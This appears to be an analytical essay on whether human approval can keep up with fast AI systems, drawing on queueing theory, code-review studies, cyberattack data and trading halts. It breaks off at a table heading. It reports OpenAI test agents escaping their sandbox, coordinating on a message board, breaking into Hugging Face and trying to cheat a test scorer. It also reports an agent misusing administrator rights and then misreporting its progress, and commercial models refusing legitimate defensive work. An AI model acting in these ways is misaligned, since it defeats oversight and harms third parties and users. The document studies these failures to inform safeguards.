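An AI that repairs an iPhone app in two minutes still has to wait for Apple to review the fix. A reviewer at the company that makes the app can read the change during that wait without adding to it, because Apple lets developers hold back an approved version until they choose to release it. A website update, however, can reach every user minutes after it passes the tests, and any longer wait is the company's choice.

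In Google's 2024 DORA survey of software developers, the fastest 19% of teams took less than a day to put a finished change into use, while the slowest 25% took between one and six months. That gap is too large to come from differences in computing speed. Most of it must come from how people schedule, check and sign off changes, so an impatient manager could remove much of the delay.

A short wait before releasing a software update widely can prevent a great deal of damage. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protects. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, it would have discovered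 the fault after about 85,000 computers had crashed. The firm had a reason to move quickly, because updates of this kind help its software recognise new attacks, and waiting would have left its customers exposed to those attacks for an hour longer.

### Whether experiments hold back a fast AI researcher

AI researchers write software, but they also train models to test their ideas, which can take anywhere from minutes to months. Programmers compete to train a small copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as fast as possible. According to an account reproduced in metacriticcapital's *Recursive self-improvement*, training took 45 minutes on eight chips in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed about 54 days on 2,048 chips for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024. Further training of an existing model can be quicker. According to Willison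 (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training one experimental model on 11 June 2026 and was already testing it on 26 June.

Researchers disagree about how much a fast AI would speed up AI research. If experiments limit progress, people will be able to keep up with AI development, but if thinking is the limit, development may outrun the people who are supposed to approve it.

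The GPT-2 contest supports the view that thinking is the limit, at least for small models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study of the contest by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Competitors had made 82 improvements, which together cut training time from 45 minutes to about 80 seconds. METR estimated that each one-percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. With runs this short, people rarely had to wait for the computer. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and the six AI models it tested on the same task made only small contributions.

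People who have worked on large models give experiments more weight. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a company that replaced each member of staff with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They guessed that AI progress would become only 2 to 20 times faster. By Amdahl's law, a twofold gain from almost unlimited thinking means that about half of today's research time goes on things that thinking cannot shorten, while a twentyfold gain puts that share at about a twentieth.

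Most of the five researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already queued waiting for computers. Small experiments take longer to write than to run, so faster programming would allow many more of them. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher noted that training on human feedback, the method that made chatbots polite and useful, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

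The five interviewees disagreed about how far better judgement could make up for a fixed supply of computers. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that random noise in the results limits any improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI that could identify them would gain a lot. The range of 2 to 20 is little more than an informed guess, because it rests on interviews with five people in March 2024, all from the interviewers' own professional networks.

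Forethought makes the case for a much faster outcome in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It considers an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers. The AI improves its own software, which makes it better at research and lets it improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. To weigh these effects, Forethought compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every six months, and concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, improvements would come faster and faster, and AI could become dramatically more capable within months.

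Forethought discusses two obstacles to that conclusion. A fixed stock of computers can run only so many experiments at a time, and training each new generation of AI may take months. Forethought answers that better software shortens experiments and training runs too. The AI's own work would then speed up its environment, whereas it does not speed up cells or missiles.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether this is already happening. They call progress a *self-sustaining acceleration* if AI speeds up its own improvement without any growth in human researchers or computing power. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves. Greater efficiency affects later progress directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find, and indirectly,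 by producing more capable AI that does better research. Each effect is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one-percent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if:

*direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1*

When efficiency doubles, improvements must arrive twice as fast to keep the growth rate constant. If the left side equals 1.2, they arrive 2.3 times as fast, and the growth rate rises by 15%. If it equals 0.8, they arrive 1.74 times as fast, and the growth rate falls by 13%.

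To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines models' results on many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make the research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain would make it 4 times as productive. The estimate is rough, and they believe the true value has been rising.

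The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Forethought asks what would happen once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure a period in which people still do much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the shift at one company from chatbots that produced short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. The dispute is over whether the loop keeps getting stronger as AI takes over more of the research, or whether a shortage of computers or data weakens it first. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the Cunningham paper's co-authors list several possible bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

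The consequences for approval depend on how long each round of improvement takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the length of the development cycle among the things outsiders should measure. Its model uses a reproduction number, a concept from epidemiology. Improvements grow from one cycle to the next when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Adding a two-day review to a 60-day cycle makes the cycle about 3% longer but does not change the reproduction number, so the review only delays a runaway process unless the reviewer refuses something. The paper also finds that a system can pass a reproduction number of 1 before its progress visibly speeds up, so reviewers cannot rely on a visible change of pace as a warning.

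### Drexler on oversight and the speed of AI development

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that human oversight need not slow AI development much. He separates basic research from applications. Basic research, such as the search for a training method that reaches the same accuracy with less computation, has clear technical measures of success, so automated systems could pursue it quickly with little human guidance. Products that act in the world need continuing guidance about what people want, but developers can provide it without holding up the basic research.

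The share-of-cycle formula shows where he is right. The table assumes the hardest case for him, an AI whose thinking takes no time.

| Work | Computing time | Approval time | Approval's share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3-minute experiment | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 77% |
| 200 such experiments in a row, approved together | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 5% |
| One 3-day experiment | 72 hours | 4 hours | 5% |
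| A 54-day training run | 54 days | 2 days | 4% |
| The same run after a tenfold gain in efficiency | 5.4 days | 2 days | 27% |

Human oversight slows large experiments only slightly, and the same is true of small ones if people approve them in batches, as with the software tests. Drexler does not propose approving each small experiment separately. The last row is closer to what Forethought expects, and in that case a company in a race would have a strong reason to drop the review. So far, companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to finish sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, yet the largest training runs still take weeks or months.

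Drexler's argument also assumes that basic research affects nothing outside the computers it runs on. If so, a company could supervise the research lightly and concentrate its supervision on the products. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in an internal test broke into another company's network.

### How fast attackers spread

CrowdStrike tracks *breakout time*, how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. According to its *2026 Global Threat Report*, criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, compared with 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Suppose a company's software raises an alarm after five minutes, an AI works out a response in 20 seconds, and cutting off the machine takes another minute. In the average case, a person has almost 23 minutes to approve the response. In the fastest case, the intruder reaches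 a second computer before the alarm.

Many companies never get to use those 23 minutes because nobody notices the intruder in time. Mandiant, Google's security firm, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders typically spent 14 days inside a network before anyone discovered them. Removing a 20-minute approval delay would have made no difference to those victims.

Attackers have also become quicker to use newly discovered flaws. Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, and it estimates minus 7 days for 2025. The average can be negative because attackers often find a flaw before its maker does. Installing the fix takes a median of 32 days for flaws in the devices that connect a company's network to the internet, according to Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. An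 hour spent approving the fix is a tiny part of that, and most of the delay comes from finding the affected machines and arranging a time to restart them.

AI agents can now carry out long attacks by themselves, at least in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results show what the agents can do when nobody responds.

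The institute limited each attempt by tokens, up to 100 million, rather than by hours. That limit is hard to convert into clock time because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and those tokens count too. If one token in fifty were new text, written at 100 tokens a second, the writing would take about five and a half hours. That is faster than the human estimate but would still give an alert defender hours to act.

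Real cases are beginning to appear. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, a secondhand account on a security website, describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. An AI agent apparently directed the attack once the intruder was inside, and it stole data from a database in under an hour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to have no internet access got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic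 scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, both published in August 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal service | |
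| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet use |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the shared service | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to the test and decided that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed the service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
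| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and spread through them | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own computers | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
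| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and began containing the agents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 23–25 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of models involved, then stopped all training and use of the main one |

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. This period starts before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations. Most of the actions failed,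 according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), but the agents replaced failed attempts quickly.

In the decisive part of the attack, the agents went from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to control of several groups of its computers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk by OpenAI. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. If an alert had taken 10 minutes to reach someone and the response had taken another hour, the person on duty would still have had more than 11 hours to investigate and approve the response.

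People at OpenAI had much longer to act. Fourteen days before the break-in, staff decided not to stop the test, and an internal team had noticed disallowed internet use more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the managers in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Much like Knight Capital's staff, they had time to decide but lacked the information. Delaying the tests' resumption on 7 July by a day would have been a minor setback for OpenAI, but it would have helped only if somebody had used the day to connect the June alert with what the other team had seen in May.

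OpenAI concluded that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The last few days of the incident, when hundreds of agents were active and nobody at OpenAI was watching them, support this conclusion more clearly than the weeks before, when a person could have stopped the test at any moment. OpenAI also says that the automatic checks on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had switched such checks off to measure what the models were capable of.

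Some of the agents had their own consent rule. When one asked the others to hold off while it prepared a step, they waited for its permission. Another agent paused after noting a problem, in its written reasoning, with running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The pause did not protect Hugging Face, because the agent that gave permission was taking part in the same attack.

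The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and some records about searches. Adrien Carreira, an employee, told Fortune that whenever the agents sent the company's cloud systems a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to cause harm would have run the commands without that setting.

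Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion, and says that AI agents analysed the attackers' records in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models the company tried first refused much of the work, because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. People had fixed those rules in advance, so they took effect instantly, but they delayed the defenders. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check a model before they need one.

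### Where attackers have to wait

A fast attacker also depends on systems it does not control. Copying 10 terabytes of stolen data over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about 22 hours, however quickly the attacker makes decisions. The agents at Hugging Face had to wait for the company's computers to process their requests, and one posted on the message board that other agents' traffic was blocking its queue.

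Some attacks need a person to make a mistake, such as opening a harmful e-mail, and that may not happen until the next working day. Attackers who want to stay hidden often slow down, because a burst of activity sets off alarms. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom then have to negotiate with its managers, which usually takes days. This delay comes too late to keep the files from being locked, but it gives the company time to restore copies and decide whether to pay.

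An attacker that is in no hurry can also wait. For two months, the agents in OpenAI's tests kept looking for a way out, and they needed to find one only occasionally.

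## The number of decisions: the limit that faster thinking does set

If a thousand copies of an AI each propose an experiment on the same morning, a careful reviewer who needs six minutes per proposal will take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read them all, however slowly the cells in those experiments grow. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the world's speed mostly determines whether people can approve what an AI does. Faster thinking and extra copies both increase the number of decisions to review without giving the reviewer more hours in the working day.

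### How a queue for approval grows

A reviewer who takes six minutes per request on average can handle ten an hour. She could keep up with nine an hour if they came at regular intervals and each took exactly six minutes. But real requests bunch together, and some take much longer than others. While she works on a hard case, more requests pile up, and she has only a tenth of her time to spare for catching up.

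Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the effect. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random, review times vary randomly around their average, and one person answers the requests in order. If an answer takes *T* hours on average, then arrivals per hour × *T* requests are in the queue at a typical moment. A new request has to wait for all of those reviews and then for its own. (The review already under way counts in full, because in this model a review that has lasted a while is likely to be a long one.) So *T* = (arrivals × *T* + 1) ÷ capacity, which rearranges to:

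*average time to an answer = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

The table applies this to a capacity of ten requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Time within which 95% get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 6 hours |
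| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 30 hours |

To answer 95% of requests within half an hour, the reviewer can accept only about four an hour and must sit idle 60% of the time. A manager who notices the idle time will be tempted to give her more work.

Reviewers don't need idle time when deadlines are long. If every request can wait 40 working hours, the same reviewer can take 9.9 an hour and still answer more than 95% in time. But no deadline is long enough if requests arrive faster than she can handle them. At 12 an hour, the backlog grows by 2 every hour and reaches 320 requests after a month of 20 eight-hour days. So even when the environment allows slow answers, there must be enough reviewers for the volume of decisions.

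At nine requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average response time from an hour to about seven and a half minutes. However, a company needs weeks to hire and train a reviewer and only minutes to start another thousand copies of an AI. The simple model also underestimates delays, since copies that start together tend to ask for approval together.

### How many agents one person can supervise

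Researchers in robotics met this problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out* in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It divides the length of a robot's whole cycle by the part that needs a person:

*fan-out = (time working alone + time needing attention) ÷ time needing attention*

An agent that works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of review has a fan-out of 36 ÷ 6, meaning one person can supervise six such agents. If 25 of the 30 minutes are thinking and 5 are waiting for software tests, an agent that thinks ten times faster needs review after 7.5 minutes, and the fan-out drops to 2.25. If the agent thinks instantly, the fan-out is about 1.8. Each review still takes 6 minutes, but reviews come more often, so one person can supervise fewer agents.

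In the laboratory example, where a five-day experiment follows 40 hours of thinking, one reviewer who spends six minutes on each review can keep up with about 1,600 agents. If the thinking were instant, the reviewer could still keep up with about 1,200, because each agent would have to wait for the cells. The objection from volume is therefore much weaker when each agent has to wait for something slow, at least until a company runs more than about a thousand agents for each reviewer.

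Fan-out overstates what a person can do because it assumes that each agent needs attention just as the reviewer finishes with another. If the six agents' working and review times vary randomly, an agent waits about 14.5 minutes for its answer instead of 6, and the group completes only about four-fifths of the work that the formula predicts. The queue cannot grow without limit, since an agent waiting for approval sends no further requests. But the waiting agents sit idle, which gives the operator a reason to drop the approval requirement.

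The formula also ignores the effort of switching between agents. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added several kinds of waiting to predictions of how many drones one operator could control. The predicted number fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening and did not know a drone needed help. A person approving the actions of software agents faces a similar problem when she returns to a task after an hour.

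### A company that doubled its output

The queueing formula assumes that reviewers under pressure keep reading with the same care, but people can also read less carefully. The best evidence of this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect.

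The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
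| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number she approved without comment doubled. This suggests that people had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and gave the extra work a quick approval or none. A silent approval isn't always careless, because some changes need no comment, but reviewers were reading larger changes and writing less about them.

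Waiting times also rose, but by less than the queueing formula predicts for a reviewer with twice the work. Pull requests the company labelled as written with AI took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of the same size by the same author.

The drop in review did no obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs than with new features. But He and colleagues warn that counting undone changes and repairs misses slow-growing problems, and they had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain. Their evidence comes from one company unusually keen on AI, and the figures on review are simple trends over time, so other changes at the company may explain part of the drop.

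Other projects have let the queue grow. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that the open-source agent project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. Many become unusable because the code changes too much before anyone looks at them. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust. Ronacher argues that once work arrives faster than people can process it, a project has to slow the inflow or throw work away. He does not think AI reviewers remove this limit, because a person still has to answer for the result and can do that only if they understand it.

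### One engineer and a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger volume of work under one person. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 he used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. About 64 agents worked at a time, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, whose model did the translation, so he has an interest in the result.

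The software company SmartBear studied 2,500 code reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised reviewers to read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need between 2,000 and 3,400 hours, or 1 to 1.7 working years, to read the new lines once. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so keeping up would have taken more than 150 reviewers reading at the top recommended speed.

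Sumner spent three hours discussing with the AI how to translate common patterns, and read the resulting guide himself. He tested the method on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Two other agents then checked each piece of work. Sumner watched the process, read samples of the old and new code side by side rather than trying to read everything, and changed the agents' instructions when the same mistake kept appearing. He approved the whole change only after it passed Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks on each main operating system.

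His one approval covered a million lines. He knows of 19 faults that the translation introduced, and his team has fixed them all. One fault broke a feature for developers because a line that looked the same in both languages did not run in the released version of the Rust program. Someone reading only the Rust code could easily have missed it.

This is encouraging evidence for approving a process instead of every product, but the conditions were unusually good. The old program showed what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and Sumner could merge the code without releasing it to users as a finished version. A company that has agents write a new payment system has no old system to compare it with.

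### Approval without reading

A single agent can also send its user too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who are repeatedly asked for consent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, originally asked before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Users could approve that many without being careless, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

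Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which judges whether a command is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands. So the danger was usually visible in the text, but most testers failed to notice it or did not act on it.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was making the classifier the default in place of approval requests. The testers had nothing at stake in the code they worked on, so they probably took less care than an engineer would with her company's database. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because testers at both stages had equally little to lose.

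Users often avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a whole class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. The number of requests makes this tempting. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who had started 2,425 sessions since December. Even spread over a full year, that would be almost ten sessions every working day, and one session can produce dozens of requests.

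As users gain experience, they let Claude Code run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News, covering the same study, adds that this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Over the same period, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users swap a gate for a switch. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but an interruption can come too late to stop a command that deletes something in a second.

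Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while also judging each step as an expert would, and the record of what the agent did is too long and scattered to follow. She learns shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to describe what it will do. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill and the knowledge of the situation that she needs to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, writing about the operators of factories and power stations.

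If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a reviewer's capacity falls as the number of decisions rises, so the queueing formula, which treats capacity as fixed, is too optimistic. They also warn that companies may train models on users' responses, so careless approvals could teach an agent that its mistakes were acceptable. Their position paper draws on earlier studies, many of them about other kinds of automation. It makes a good case that skills decline, but does not measure how fast this happens to people who supervise agents.

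### Which decisions need a person

Most of what an agent does is trivial or easy to undo, so nobody needs to approve it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent. Reviewing all 98 at six minutes each would take almost ten hours, while reviewing those two would take 12 minutes.

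The world also limits how many consequential actions an AI can take. A laboratory with 50 places in its incubators, each occupied for five days by one experiment, can start only ten experiments a day. A thousand AIs could propose many more, but the laboratory only has to approve the ones it can run, which is an hour's reading. In general:

*consequential actions per day = places available ÷ days each action occupies a place*

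The same limit applies to factories, ships and operating theatres, but not to e-mails, payments or website changes, because a computer can handle thousands of those an hour. The number of decisions is therefore the biggest problem in software, where each approval also adds proportionally more delay because the other waits are short.

People can group requests as well. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Some of this gap may exist because plans contain more to disagree with or because users reject some plans out of taste, but a person who rejects two plans in five is evidently reading them. An engineer who approves one plan covering 40 commands focuses on the goal and the method, which she can judge better than the text of a command.

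Asking less often may also improve the answers, though on the published figures the improvement is modest. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a tired reviewer who sees them all and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will catch about one dangerous request in every four batches of 1,000. If a filter instead passes her only the 50 most serious requests, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, and she catches 17% of those 4, the rate for testers early in a session, she will catch about 0.7 per batch. That is nearly three times as many, but she still misses most of them. Sending a reviewer fewer requests helps only if she also has the time, information and motivation to examine them.

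The reply also depends on who decides which actions are trivial. If the agent decides, a confused or dishonest agent can mislabel the action a person most needs to see. An operator can avoid relying on the agent by fixing the categories in advance, for example by requiring approval for any payment or any change to a shared record. But even accurate categories classify each action separately.

### Harm from many small steps

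The agent that Wang and colleagues describe had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, it used its administrator's rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different person and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer would probably have questioned the change of name. But if she had seen only the message, she would have approved it as a polite question to a colleague, because the mistake lay in the connection between the steps.

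Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in which teams of agents worked on tasks together. The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI annotated the runs, and in 37 of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, it placed the error at an earlier step than human labellers had.

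If the pattern holds, a person who approves only the last important step will often see an action that looks reasonable but rests on an early mistake. Approving the plan at the start would not be enough either, because only 37 of the 95 errors arose while agents were setting the task's terms or choosing what to do next, and some of those choices came after the work had begun. The other 58 arose while agents carried out steps, interpreted results, checked the work or tried to recover. To catch them, a reviewer needs to see the evidence the agent has ignored, which takes longer than reading its next request.

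Other harms come from actions that are harmless individually. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report. Congress made this splitting a crime in 1986. An AI agent could do the same without criminal intent. If a company requires approval for payments above $500 and an agent pays a supplier $499 a thousand times, it spends $499,000 without asking anyone. Knight Capital's faulty program made four million trades, and hardly any would have worried someone who saw only that trade.

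A company can deal with such cases by requiring the agent to ask for consent once its payments to any supplier total $500 in a month. The reviewer then faces one decision about a sum of money, and faster thinking doesn't add to her work. This works because payments can be added together. Some harms have no common unit, and an operator may not know what to count until the damage is done.

Code in a large program is an example. Ronacher writes that more and more people tell him they no longer know what is in their own code. A programmer can undo a small change in a minute on the day it takes effect, so reviewing it seems a poor use of time. Six months later, hundreds of other changes may depend on it, and the people who approved them one by one may no longer understand the program well enough to undo the original change safely.

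## Ways to make more time for approval

People built many of the systems that give them too little time to decide, so they can redesign some of them to allow more. Nobody can slow down a missile or a dividing cell, but an exchange can pause trading for five minutes and a bank can hold a payment overnight. Such measures move the deadline later, which lengthens the approval window however fast the AI works. They also cause delays when nothing has gone wrong.

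### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, fears about Greek government debt had already pushed American share prices down about 4%. Prices then fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its findings.

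The trouble started in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 an investment firm began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the firm's program, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the firm had taken more than five hours.

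The rule failed because trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In the 14 seconds before the halt, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster even as real buyers disappeared.

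*Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the futures trade publication FOW, reports that by 2:45:28 the price of the E-Mini had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The firm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

At that moment, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, "prices stabilized", according to the staff report quoted by the journalist Drum (2010). The E-Mini then began to recover, and the fund followed.

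The five-second pause was too short for anyone to approve anything, but it gave buyers' programs time to place orders before more sales went through. The price rose even though the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, which suggests that the pause, and not just an end to the selling, helped the price recover. But this happened only once, and buyers might have returned at that price anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short if major news broke.

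Individual shares had no common halt, and their prices kept crashing for several minutes. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm using it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Sell orders then met placeholder bids of one cent, and shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for that price.

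The New York Stock Exchange also slowed its trading on its own. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected the slowdown made the fall worse, because the same shares kept trading on other exchanges. The E-Mini halt stopped everyone at once because the contract traded on only one exchange.

### Trading halts and exchange delays since 2010

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a share on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Regulators later replaced it with price bands. The table lists the main rules that followed.

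| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
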